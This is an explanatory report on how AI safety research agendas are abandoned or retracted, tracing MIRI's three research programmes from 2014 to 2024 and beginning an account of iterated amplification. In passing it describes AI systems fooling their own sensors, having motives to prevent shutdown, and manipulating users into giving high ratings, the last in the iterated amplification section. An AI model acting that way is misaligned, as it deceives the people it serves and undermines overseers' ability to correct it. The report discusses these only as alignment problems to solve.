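# How AI safety research agendas end: quiet abandonment and explicit retraction

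## What it means to abandon or retract a research agenda

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Its technical core is alignment. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes alignment as the problem of keeping the objectives and behaviour of highly capable systems acceptably compatible with human values. Researchers disagree about how to approach this problem and organise much of their work into research agendas. A research agenda is a stated set of problems and methods, with reasons for expecting the work to help. It usually spans several papers and sometimes several organisations.

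Research agendas tend to begin with a public paper or post that argues for them, but their endings are less public. Some teams publish an account of what failed, but often the papers stop, the people leave, or the work continues under another name. How an agenda ends matters to people outside the team, because anyone choosing a problem to work on would like to know who has already tried it and how it went.

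### Agendas and papers

The *Research Agendas* topic page on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment work appears, gives a shorter definition that covers both the areas people are working on and the areas they think others should work on. An agenda is therefore partly an invitation, and people who never join the organisation that issued it may spend years on it.

*Methodology*, from a yearly survey of technical AI safety, describes sorting a year of work, up to November 2025, into about 70 agendas. It defines an agenda as a loose grouping of papers and organisations linked by similar methods, similar aims or simply the same circle of people. A paper or organisation may belong to several agendas. Some agendas have clear leadership, but others have none, so nobody is in a position to announce that they are over.

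The agenda of the alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, illustrates how an agenda differs from a paper. It starts with training AI systems to be honest. The team aims to do this through scalable oversight, which means methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot judge unaided. It plans to combine theory about where training converges with experiments on what training produces, and to fund outside specialists to work on well-defined subproblems.

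Suppose a paper under this agenda proves that a certain training set-up always settles on honest answers. Another researcher might then find a set-up that meets every assumption of the theorem but produces a model that lies. The paper's claim would be false, but the agenda would survive, since the team could prove something weaker or try a different set-up. An agenda can also end without anyone showing that any of its claims are false. For example, the theorems in a dozen papers might all be correct, but the team might move on after five years because their assumptions never come close to fitting a real model.

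Philosophers of science faced the same mismatch decades ago. Thomas Kuhn, Imre Lakatos and Larry Laudan all judged science by units larger than the single theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*, Kuhn's unit, the paradigm, could persist through minor theoretical changes, so he could distinguish revision from wholesale rejection. Laudan also distinguished accepting a theory, which is close to believing it, from pursuing it, which means deciding to work on it. A recent philosophy paper, *Rationally warranted promise*, uses Laudan's distinction and treats pursuit as an economic question of costs and benefits.

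A research agenda is a matter of pursuit rather than belief: it is a bet that a line of work will produce something valuable. A researcher can sensibly work on an idea that will probably fail if success would be valuable enough, or drop an idea she believes is sound because it would take too many resources. There is no agreed rule for when to give up. Lakatos allowed scientists to stay with a declining programme as long as they could tolerate the risk, and critics replied that his account could then no longer claim to be strict. Researchers therefore have to judge when to stop, and outsiders can learn from that decision only if they can see the reasons for it.

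### Five ways an agenda can end

In quiet abandonment, the least visible ending, work on an agenda stops or shrinks without anyone saying publicly that it has ended. The last paper looks like any other and may well list future work that nobody goes on to do.

In an announced ending, the people responsible say publicly that they have stopped or cut back the work. Even if they give no reasons, readers can stop waiting for the next paper, and anyone who wants to take over the problem knows that it is available, though not whether it is worth pursuing.

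An explained ending is an announced ending with reasons specific enough for an outsider to check or use. For example, a team might report that its method lost to a simple baseline on three named tasks and include the scores. "The results fell short of our hopes" is too vague to count. The explanation may take the form of a post-mortem, an account written after a project ends that covers what the team tried, what failed and the likely cause. It may also rest on a negative result, a finding that a method did not do what people hoped it would. Healthy agendas produce negative results too, and most negative results do not end an agenda.

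An explicit retraction is a public statement by authors that a claim they made, or the case for an agenda, no longer holds. Formally withdrawing a journal paper is one form of retraction. A retraction need not stop any work, since authors can take back a claim about how well their method performed and continue the same agenda. They can also end an agenda without retracting anything they published under it.

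Lastly, the work may continue under another name or at another organisation. Researchers take their problems with them when they change jobs, or a newer project absorbs the useful part of an old one. To someone following the original team's publications, this looks the same as quiet abandonment. Surveys can also mislead. *Methodology* split and merged many agendas between editions, and replaced its top-level division into "control" and "understanding" with one into "black-box" and "white-box" methods. It warns that its categories are specific to one year, so a heading can disappear from the list while the people under it continue the same work.

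Any of these can be partial. A team that lowers an agenda's priority may go from eight people to one, or keep the idea in reserve until better models arrive. It may still think the agenda is sound but see better uses for its people's time. An agenda has ended at an organisation when nobody there is working on it and nobody plans to. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether an agenda has ended or only become a lower priority, partly because papers come out months after the work behind them, and partly because an organisation that has no intention of returning to an agenda may be more comfortable writing that it is not pursuing it "at present".

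### Why work stops, and why outsiders cannot tell

Work on an agenda can stop for at least five reasons, and each would give a newcomer different advice.

| Why the work stopped | What a newcomer should do |
|---|---|
| The idea is unsound | Leave it alone, or find a way round the specific flaw |
| The execution was poor | Try again with better experiments |
| Progress was too slow | Try again if tools or models have improved since |
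| Money or staff went | Consider picking it up, since the idea is as promising as it was |
| Something better appeared | Look at the replacement first |

In all five rows, the publication list looks the same, with papers up to some year and then none. How much this gap should count against the idea depends on how often sound agendas also stop producing papers, which can't be learned from the list. The reasons for stopping also overlap. Slow progress drives funders away, and a researcher who says she left for a better job may have left because she had privately stopped believing in the work.

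The team itself may not know whether the idea or the execution was at fault. The natural way to find out is for someone else to try, but there is little sign that this happens much. Navaie coded ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study and found that none cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external red-team study (an attempt by outsiders to break the result) of its central claim. The sample is tiny, one person did all the coding, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such checks runs from zero to about 28%. The measure is also harsh, because a paper can hardly cite a replication published after it. Still, the finding fits a field in which outsiders mostly depend on what authors choose to tell them. Nine of the ten papers did include a substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risk.

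Work on an agenda may also continue after publication stops. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that from about 2022, companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI restricted what their staff could publish and post as they began to commercialise their products. A former OpenAI employee described the company's review process to the outlet as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. Secrecy can also have a safety motive. *AI safety* (2020), a survey of the literature, noted that some organisations had decided to keep most of their work unpublished for security reasons.

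*Methodology* keeps two lists. One is for agendas and organisations that had no public output that year but are "active otherwise", and the other, headed "Graveyard", is for those known to be inactive. People in the field complain that there is no register of abandoned work, and this is about the closest thing to one. *Methodology* reports gathering more than 3,000 links and then asking the people involved in most of the agendas whether anything had been missed. A newcomer without those contacts would have trouble filling in either list.

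### Forums in place of journals

The survey *AI safety* noted that a good deal of interesting AI safety research came out at best as preprints (papers posted online without peer review), and otherwise in blogs and their comments. According to *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), researchers spread their ideas across different media for speed, which makes the field opaque and hard for young researchers to enter.

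The team behind LessWrong deliberately chose a forum when it launched the AI Alignment Forum in 2018. It wrote that two decades earlier it might have put its effort into a conference or a journal, but that a forum now promised faster and more comprehensive peer review. The site's later FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, invites any thought that a researcher would raise with a colleague in the lab. It also expresses the hope that the forum will be "the archive and library of the field". These aims conflict a little, because people say things to a colleague that they would not expect to see archived.

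Researchers also had few good places to publish instead. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal that first invited submissions in 2026, argue that traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the alignment literature, while machine learning conferences lean towards short-term capabilities. They also say that feedback on forums is very uneven and that experts often review only the most popular posts.

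For this report's purposes, the main thing forums lack is a retraction procedure. Journals have one, at least on paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, revised its guidelines in 2025. According to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, editors should correct a small error that leaves the conclusions standing and retract a paper when there is clear evidence that its findings are unreliable. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* adds that editors should act as soon as possible, even if the authors do not respond, and publish the notice where anyone can read it for free. If an inquiry will take months, they should warn readers in the meantime.

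Journals don't always meet this standard. Nancy Chescheir, who chairs the committee, told Retraction Watch that journals sometimes state in a notice only that the paper has been retracted, which is equivalent to a bare announcement. But someone other than the author is responsible for acting, and the notice becomes part of the record.

The AI Alignment Forum's FAQ covers membership and submissions but gives no procedure for correcting or withdrawing a post. Authors who change their minds can edit the old text, put a note at the top, write a new post or do nothing. Some choose to report back, though no editor would press them to. For example, the list on LessWrong includes Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda of July 2018 and her status report on it from April 2023.

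Better procedures would only partly close the gap, because journals retract findings rather than whole agendas. If an agenda produced twenty correct papers but failed to achieve its aim, an editor has nothing to retract. The Alignment Journal partly addresses this. It publishes a permanent version of record and asks for more negative results, including attempts to formalise an idea that "failed for an articulable reason". But it declines agenda and position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. A team could publish the theorem that ended its agenda there, but probably not a plain account of how it lost patience with the work.

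### Four questions for every case

Since no official record settles how an agenda ended, the same four questions apply to each of the cases that follow.

1. Did the people responsible announce the ending? A departure reported in the press, or a project page that goes stale, does not count.
2. Did they give reasons, and could an outsider check or use them? Reasons that would fit any project at all are close to none.
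3. Did they release data or methods? A team can explain itself candidly and still leave others unable to rerun the experiment, and the reverse happens when code stays online with no word about why its authors left.
4. Did anyone later use the information, for instance to avoid a dead end, repair the method or restart the work on better terms?

The fourth question is the hardest to answer. A researcher who reads a post-mortem and picks another topic without saying why leaves no trace, so the visible uses of post-mortems are a minimum count.

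## MIRI: three research programmes and three kinds of ending, 2014 to 2024

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, was among the first organisations to work on AI alignment. It started three research programmes between 2014 and 2017, and by mid-2024 it had stopped or cut back all of them. The oldest, agent foundations, covered theoretical questions about what agents and good reasoning are. A machine learning agenda followed in 2016, and a mostly secret engineering programme in 2017. MIRI told the public something about each ending, but how useful this was to outsiders varied a great deal, even though Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky led its research for most of that time.

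### Agent foundations and logical induction

MIRI posted its first technical research agenda, *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, in late 2014. Benja Fallenstein and Soares wrote it, according to *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, a forum post from the same day. Nobody knew how a smarter-than-human system would work, so nobody could test safety measures on one. In the agenda, they therefore chose problems that almost any sufficiently advanced system would face. They also wanted the problems to be uncrowded, and tractable in the sense of being concrete and open to immediate progress.

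MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* describes the aim as developing basic concepts and theory that future engineers would need. The agenda had six research areas, and MIRI's later progress reports use these headings:

- Naturalised induction: how can a reasoner learn about a world that contains the reasoner?
- Logical uncertainty: how should it assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not yet proved or disproved?
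- Decision theory: how should it choose when other agents can predict its choice?
- Vingean reflection: how can it trust a successor that is smarter than itself, and whose actions it therefore cannot predict in detail?
- Error tolerance: how can its designers make sure that their mistakes do little harm and that they can still correct it?
- Value specification: how can they tell it what they want?

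The work on logical uncertainty went best. In July 2016, MIRI promised news of a "major breakthrough" in this area within weeks (*New paper*, 2016), which turned out to be logical induction. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. But someone who hasn't calculated the billionth digit of pi can sensibly assign a 10% chance to it being a 7, even though the digit is fixed. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns such probabilities and revises them as it proves more theorems.

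The definition treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the statement is true. An algorithm qualifies if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. If a long series of true statements followed a simple pattern and an algorithm kept pricing them at 10%, a trader who noticed the pattern could buy every time and grow rich, so the algorithm would fail the test. An algorithm that passes must therefore learn such patterns, often long before it can prove each statement.

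In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) wrote that he was excited by MIRI's progress in understanding rather than by any particular theorem. A few years earlier, nobody at MIRI could write down a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, even in principle. By 2018 they had one, called logical induction. He called this kind of progress deconfusion, meaning that it made it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Machine learning researchers were not using logical induction, and Soares said it was not intended for them to use.

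The result had some mathematical uses. Vanessa Kosoy, for example, built on it to get a cleaner method for predicting sequences that have nothing to do with logic. But it is hard to end an agenda aimed at deconfusion on the basis of evidence, because there is no benchmark that could show it has failed. Whether it is going well, or fast enough, is largely a judgement made by the people doing it.

### The machine learning agenda of 2016

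Agent foundations research made no assumptions about when advanced AI would arrive or what it would look like. By 2016, deep learning was doing so well that MIRI wanted a second line of research in case its successors led to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. In May, MIRI (2016) announced that half its team, three people, would spend most of their time on this for at least a year. They were Patrick LaVictoire, Andrew Critch and the researcher who wrote the announcement.

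The full agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), surveyed eight research areas. MIRI illustrated most of them with small examples in its announcements.

| Problem | The behaviour MIRI wanted |
|---|---|
| Identifying ambiguity | A classifier that has only seen tanks on cloudy days asks for help with a tank in sunshine |
| Imitating humans robustly | A system copies how a person does a task, including aspects that an automatic check would miss |
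| Informed oversight | A system that writes stories also gives its supervisor the information needed to spot plagiarism |
| Goals about the environment | A system puts a strawberry in the room instead of fooling its own sensors |
| Conservative concepts | A system that makes burritos avoids tiny ones that only technically count |
| Measuring impact | A system told to build a house does not knock down the neighbours' houses for materials |
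| Mild optimisation | A system stops once it has done the job well enough |
| Averting instrumental incentives | A system has no motive to prevent its own shutdown or to gather resources |

MIRI hoped that a system with all these features would be much safer than a system with one, and it saw the list's breadth as a hedge in case some problems proved unsolvable. It also pointed out in July that several of the problems overlapped with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an agenda that researchers at Google Brain and elsewhere had just published. MIRI's "impact measures", for example, were close to the other agenda's "avoiding negative side effects".

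In August MIRI (2016) confirmed that about half of its research effort would go to the agenda, which Jessica Taylor would lead. Stuart Armstrong and Ryan Carey had joined those who would work on it. Soares expected modest progress by the end of the year, though he said breakthroughs were hard to forecast in such a new programme.

MIRI published *2017 Updates and Strategy* in April 2017. In it, Soares rated past progress and predicted progress for the year ahead, both on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable).

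| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | Forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalised induction | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 1 | 2 | 1 |

MIRI classed most of the machine learning agenda under error tolerance and value specification. Soares had forecast a 3 for both in 2016, and the agenda fell short of that within months of its launch. This was weak evidence for abandoning it, because MIRI had spent much of the first half of 2016 writing up older results and research proposals, and had barely begun the new work when he scored it.

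MIRI did not say in the April update that the agenda was ending, or that it no longer planned to give the agenda half of its research time. It also gave no new figure for the share of staff working on it. But there were signs that a careful reader could notice. Taylor, who led the agenda, was working with two colleagues on a different problem, which was whether an idealised method of learning from data could give rise to parts with goals of their own. MIRI related that problem most closely to naturalised induction. MIRI was also moving effort into new exploratory research that it did not intend to publish for the time being.

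The same update gives an argument for doing more of the machine learning work. MIRI's staff had come to think that AGI might arrive sooner than they had assumed, and was therefore more likely to resemble existing machine learning. MIRI had designed the agenda for that situation. By the institute's own reasoning, the eight problems had become more important at about the time it came to expect little progress on them. Both can be true, but a reader would want to know how MIRI had weighed the problems' importance against their tractability.

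MIRI was still presenting the agenda publicly in 2017. That February, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* gave a general audience a quick survey of the kinds of problems MIRI was working on under the agenda. MIRI also held a research workshop on the agenda that year.

In November 2018, MIRI published its overdue review of 2017, reporting that it had reduced its focus on the agenda during that year (MIRI, 2018). It still considered the problems highly important and revisited them regularly, but had so far found the work "less obviously tractable" than its other agendas. MIRI had also spent just under $2.1 million against an estimate of $2.25 million, and said the largest deviation came from the agenda's researchers "moving on (on good terms) to other projects". Since MIRI was explaining why it had underspent, this presumably means that the researchers had left the organisation.

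The two passages don't make clear whether the researchers lost interest and left because the problems proved hard, or left for their own reasons and MIRI chose not to replace them. A newcomer considering work on impact measures would draw different lessons from each explanation. The phrase "less obviously tractable" doesn't help a newcomer choose between the eight problems, and it is also relative to MIRI's other projects, one of which was secret.

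The scorecard does not help either, because in the 2018 review MIRI replaced the old headings with new ones, and neither error tolerance nor value specification appears among them. By then MIRI had filed most of the machine learning agenda under "robust delegation", which also covered the old work on Vingean reflection. MIRI gave robust delegation a 4 for 2017 and listed progress on how an agent can trust its successors first. The change has an innocent explanation, since Scott Garrabrant had reorganised the whole agenda that year, but it meant that nobody could look up how the work MIRI dropped had scored in its last year.

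This barely counts as an announced ending. The announcement came more than a year after the researchers had shifted their effort elsewhere, in a document that only committed followers of MIRI were likely to read closely, and the reason given would apply to almost any abandoned project. Research on several of the agenda's problems continued because other groups were already studying them under other names.

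### The 2017 programme and the case for secrecy

Much of MIRI's effort went instead into research that its leaders began in 2017. They wanted a way to build powerful AI without gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts a network's internal numbers slightly after each batch of examples, in whichever direction reduces its errors. After enough adjustments the network performs well, but nobody has designed its inner workings and nobody can easily read them. Soares thought an AGI system built this way would be too opaque to align in practice.

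He described the alternative only in outline. MIRI wanted entirely new foundations for optimisation, as broadly applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start. It also wanted to find out which parts of thinking could be made understandable without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI, and to test some of the deeper alignment problems in software. The ideas came from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. The researchers wrote much of their code in the programming language Haskell, and MIRI set out to hire engineers as well as theorists.

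Soares did not expect the new algorithms to do practical work, such as sorting pictures of cats, for a while, and he conceded that outsiders would have to judge progress mostly from abstract arguments. Still, he wrote, "None of us expect this research to die soon," and some of his colleagues hoped that it would eventually offer a way to approach the whole list of basic alignment problems.

Outsiders could not judge the abstract arguments either, because MIRI did not publish them. In April 2017 it said it would keep the exploratory work private at least until late that year. By November 2018 it was keeping most of its research private. Under the policy, which Soares called "nondisclosed-by-default", a result stayed inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio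 silent* (2018) described MIRI as the first prominent group to stop publishing all its findings openly, and the move as the most extreme response Axios had seen to worries about dangerous research.

Soares's best-known reason was the risk that alignment research would help people build more powerful AI. He gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic computes with upper and lower bounds, so that a programmer knows how large the rounding error can be. It makes calculations more reliable but no faster, so publishing it could not speed up AI. Probability theory, by contrast, cannot classify a photograph by itself, but researchers relied on it to discover modern machine learning. Soares did not know which of the two a successful theory of alignment would resemble, and he thought it could take years to find out where an insight led.

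Other reasons concerned how research gets done. MIRI's staff had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, and reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussion private. Writing for outsiders also took time. Soares compared MIRI's notes to Michael Faraday's laboratory journals, which most physicists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into equations.

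He acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit people, get feedback from outside researchers and persuade donors that its work deserved support, and that other groups would lose whatever help its results might have given them. He planned to compensate for the recruiting difficulty and was not very worried about the loss to other groups. He expected MIRI to bear the other two drawbacks in full, but still thought the policy would speed up its research considerably.

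Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI for years, came to the opposite view. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he wrote that secret research lacks the feedback loops of public research, and he had the impression that this slows it down significantly. He also doubted the plan for turning secret results into a safer world. There had always been an idea at MIRI that something would happen if they came up with something good enough, but it was never clear to him what that would be.

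Neither side had measurements. Soares had reports from researchers who liked working in closed rooms, and Demski had several years' experience of the policy and a "somewhat burned-out feeling" about it. The programme later went slowly, which fits Demski's view but would also have happened if the problem was just very hard. MIRI had no comparable public project that could help distinguish the two explanations.

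Soares's post suggests that secrecy also affected work outside the secret programme. He writes that while working on the new research he had come across a solution to the original version of a problem from the agent foundations agenda, about how agents can trust their successors. He said a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually", since he was no longer putting much time into papers.

### "Largely failed": the announcement of December 2020

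In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress on the new research but disappointment with the concrete results. A year later it announced that its senior staff had become more pessimistic about the whole approach (MIRI 2020). Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", by which he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep putting their main efforts into it.

He then offered three possible causes but said he could not tell which was right: MIRI might have carried out the work badly, the domain might be inherently difficult, or the underlying theory might be flawed. If MIRI did the work badly, another team would have a reason to try again. A much larger effort might still succeed if the domain is very hard, but a flawed theory would be a reason to stay away.

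Soares was clearer about why MIRI was stopping before it knew the answer. He argued that researchers need to finish alignment work before someone builds AGI. If a project is too slow, they should drop it and look for another that has a real chance of being ready in time, even if the slow one would eventually succeed. The argument is sound, but whether it justifies stopping a particular project depends on how much time is left and whether there is anything better to switch to. MIRI had no replacement, and it was about as pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals it had seen from others.

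Many of MIRI's staff, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory and thought that someone might rescue the projects by finding out what had gone wrong in the approach. Some researchers set out to do that, others turned to different experiments, and some left because MIRI was moving away from the work they were best suited to.

This was a remarkable thing for an organisation that depends on donations to publish. MIRI spent about $7.4 million in 2020, up from just under $2.1 million in 2017. Both figures cover more than this programme, and the 2020 total includes the cost of moving staff during the pandemic, but MIRI described the 2017 research as its largest focus over the preceding years. In 2020 it also received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. MIRI could have reported steady progress for another year, and few outsiders would have been able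 to dispute it. It also decided against a formal fundraiser that winter, saying that it would make its case to donors once it had firmer plans.

MIRI had now disclosed the failure but had not published the work, so outsiders could learn mainly that a well-funded group had spent several years looking for an alternative to gradient descent and that its leaders had lost faith in their own attempt. This ought to make anyone think the task is harder than they had assumed. It ought also to correct the impression, which some people had taken from Soares's confidence in 2018, that the private research was impressive.

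Beyond that, the announcement is of little use. A mathematician in 2021 with an idea for a training method designed to be transparent might know that MIRI had tried something fitting the same description, but she could not tell whether it was the same idea, how far MIRI got or where it got stuck. She could write to MIRI, since Soares had invited researchers with similar interests to get in touch, but she would have to know about the invitation and rely on a private favour.

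Publishing the details might not have settled the cause, since Soares had seen all the work and still could not choose between his three explanations. But a fresh reader can sometimes find an error that the people closest to a theory have missed, and the mathematician could have used even a list of the obstacles MIRI hit to judge whether she was likely to face them too.

The disclosure policy made such a list unlikely, whatever anyone at MIRI intended. It was meant to keep dangerous successes private, but it would tend to keep failures private too, because it required a reason to release something, usually a specific benefit to safety, and a theory that has just failed rarely has one. Somebody would also have had to write it up while the staff were leaving or looking for new projects.

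By 2020, MIRI had less cause for caution by its own reasoning. In 2018 Soares had written that the danger of helping AI developers matters less if AGI is near, because developers would then reach it with existing methods and have little time to use MIRI's ideas. In 2020 he gave the likely nearness of AGI as part of the reason for stopping the research. If AGI was near enough to justify stopping, the case for keeping the results secret had also become weaker. He might have replied, as he had said in 2018, that he was unsure about the timing and did not want to rely on a policy that was safe only if AGI was near. That's a fair answer, but it would justify secrecy almost indefinitely.

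### Which agenda had failed?

Some readers were not sure what MIRI had given up. Soon after the announcement, someone asked on LessWrong, *What Are Some Alternative Approaches to Understanding Agency/Intelligence?* The poster believed that MIRI had abandoned its main approach to agent foundations and wanted to collect other ideas, adding that analysing thought experiments mathematically was far from the only way to study agency.

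A second reader had understood the announcement differently, as saying that MIRI had dropped a secret project to build a new kind of AI but was still working on agent foundations. The author was not convinced, because MIRI had written about regrouping and perhaps committing to an entirely new approach, which sounded as though little effort would go into anything like its pre-2017 work.

Rob Bensinger, who handled MIRI's research communications, then said the second reader was right. MIRI was scaling back the research it had started in 2017 but continuing its work on agent foundations. The author replied that he had used "agent foundations" broadly, to mean any attempt to understand agency at a fundamental level, and had not meant to suggest that MIRI had abandoned the specific agenda of that name. He reworded the question and linked to the correction.

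The misunderstanding was partly about words, and it lasted only until a staff member saw the thread. But it was an easy mistake to make. In 2018 Soares had told readers that the new research was closely related to agent foundations, and that people who were not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by the new work. A reader who believed him could reasonably conclude that the failure of one reflected badly on the other. In the 2020 announcement, MIRI described new public work on agency by Garrabrant and Kosoy, but warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole. Readers could not check which parts of MIRI's research shared the failed assumptions.

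A false report of this kind can damage an agenda. If the correction had come a month later, or in a thread that fewer people read, a student choosing a topic might have passed over agent foundations because its inventors had supposedly said they had abandoned it. The inventors did say something close to that three and a half years later.

### The closure of the agent foundations team

In 2021 and 2022 MIRI looked for more promising plans while supporting both agent foundations and the 2017 research on a smaller scale, but found none that its leaders wanted to concentrate on. It changed direction because of the public reaction to ChatGPT and the models that followed it. Politicians and ordinary people were more willing to take the risk of human extinction seriously than MIRI had expected.

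In October 2023, MIRI said in *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team* (2023) that technical research was no longer its top priority. It set out the new strategy at length in January 2024 and summarised the reasons in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). MIRI had become increasingly pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt development of the most advanced AI for long enough to find another way forward. It would therefore put policy work and public communication first. One staff member dissented in the January document, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term.

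At that point, MIRI still promised to support technical research programmes. In May, MIRI (2024) again described the change as a matter of priorities. In its 14 June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue their work as independent researchers.

MIRI gave the announcement only three paragraphs among other news, but it explained its reasons. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within the organisation. As AI advanced, they had grown more pessimistic about such work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes" and had turned to other things. Senior staff considered giving the team a different focus or moving it to fiscal sponsorship. Under fiscal sponsorship, the team would have run itself under MIRI's legal umbrella with money raised for that purpose. They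 decided it was best to part ways. MIRI praised the team's work and retracted none of it.

This explanation is more useful to an outsider than either of the earlier ones because much of the work was public. A reader can look at logical induction, or at Demski and Garrabrant's 2018 introduction to the agenda, and decide whether the work seems promising. A reader can also reassess the reason for stopping, which depends on how soon AGI will arrive. Somebody who expects it later than Yudkowsky does, or who thinks that AI systems will soon speed up mathematical research, can accept everything MIRI wrote and still continue the work.

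In the replies to *MIRI updates*, the LessWrong copy of the newsletter, one commenter could not see how the closure fitted the new strategy. If MIRI was campaigning for a long pause in AI development, they argued, the point was to use the extra time, and research that was otherwise too slow might be what was needed during a pause. They asked why MIRI would not at least offer the team a legal home.

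A member of MIRI's staff answered that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. He said its leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it, though he thought it was good that the research existed. This is a different reason from the one in the newsletter, or at least an additional one, because a shortage of time would apply equally to all slow research. If MIRI was willing to fund other work that might be useful only after a pause, its leaders must also have thought agent foundations was less promising than the alternatives. MIRI did not explain why in either the newsletter or the reply.

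Another reader wrote that a post-mortem on the agent foundations work would be really interesting. It could have covered, for example, which of the original research areas were dead ends, whether logical induction had led where Soares hoped it would, and what the team would do differently with another ten years. The three paragraphs in the newsletter were too short to cover this, and the people who had done the research did not write them.

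### Agent foundations after MIRI

The team's members considered the research unfinished. Demski wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team, a blunter description than MIRI's own, and a little over a month later he still had no job. He had asked people inside and outside MIRI what to do next, and several told him to continue roughly the same work. He opened an account through which readers could fund him directly and went back to agent foundations.

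Demski's main interest was a problem from the original agenda. If an AI system can rewrite itself or build a successor, under what conditions will the new version keep the properties that made the old one safe? The old system has to trust the new one on general grounds, such as an understanding of the new one's goals, because the new one may be smarter and its actions too hard to predict in each situation. Demski hoped such results would also show when people can justifiably trust an AI system. He planned to work more openly than he had at MIRI, with public discussions and more posts.

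Others tried to find the team a new home. One reader had drafted an open letter protesting against the closure, but changed his mind after talking to the researchers. He came to think they would be better off in their own organisation, where they could raise money and set their own agendas, than in one that had little hope for their work. He was helping them arrange this. They had not yet agreed on a leader or a common agenda, so the most likely short-term outcome was an umbrella organisation for individual researchers.

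The agenda therefore ended at MIRI, but research on it continued. People who had worked together for years, with salaries and a shared plan, were now applying for grants individually. Demski reported that the decision and the search for work had taken up much of his research time in the first half of 2024. An agenda in this condition can easily fade away without anyone deciding to end it.

When a forum user called Roko asked later in 2024 what MIRI was doing, its communications staff listed a technical governance team and some continuing alignment research, "though much less than before".

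The following year, a MIRI employee judged the old work more favourably. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025), the employee wrote that the agent foundations team had been "a slam dunk at the time" and that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. The employee added that this was a personal opinion, not the position of MIRI or its leaders. The comment was also a reply to the question of why anyone should give MIRI money, so it may not be a detached assessment.

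The opinion is compatible with the decision to close the team, because an agenda can change how people in a field think and still be too slow to help with the systems that companies are about to build. But the claim about influence also has critics. MIRI had started from the idea that people are confused about agency and lack the right concepts to discuss it. *We are confused about agency*, a post on LessWrong, calls this an overstatement, and its author puts the chance that the idea is simply wrong at about 65%. On this view, decision theory, economics, game theory and several other fields already have an extensive literature on agency, so people may be ignorant or uncertain about parts of the subject without being confused about the whole. If that is right, the agenda had a weakness from the beginning, unrelated to deadlines, and the people who carry it on would do well to address this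 objection first.

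## Iterated amplification and factored cognition at OpenAI and Ought

While MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, Paul Christiano at OpenAI assumed that ordinary machine learning would produce powerful AI and looked for a safe way to train it. His best-known proposal was iterated amplification. OpenAI tried it on toy problems, and a small nonprofit called Ought tested whether people could divide up their thinking in the way it requires. By mid-2021 the three researchers who wrote OpenAI's paper had all left the company, and by 2022 Ought was building a research assistant. Whether this agenda ended is less clear than it was for MIRI's programmes, because AI companies went on to use methods that resemble parts of it.

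### How the method works

Training a model requires some way to tell good answers from bad ones. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) pointed out that nobody has a way to do this for the hardest tasks. For example, people can't reliably judge a design for a city's transit system by looking at it, and building it to find out would take years. Developers may instead train on a stand-in such as user-reported satisfaction, and a capable model may then learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

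Iterated amplification builds the missing training signal out of easier questions:

1. A person takes a hard question and splits it into subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train a new model to give that final answer directly.
5. The new model takes over from the old copies, and the process starts again.

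A simplified version of one of the paper's tasks shows how this builds up. There are eight rooms, each with a one-way door. Room 1's door leads to room 4, room 4's to room 7, room 7's to room 2, and room 2's to room 6. The question is where you end up after going through a given number of doors. For each question, the person may take only two steps, each of which is either looking up one door or asking the model.

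In the first round the model is untrained, so the person does the work. She is asked which room you reach from room 1 after going through two doors. She looks up room 1, sees that it leads to room 4, then looks up room 4 and answers "room 7". She does this for many starting rooms, and the model learns to answer two-door questions by itself.

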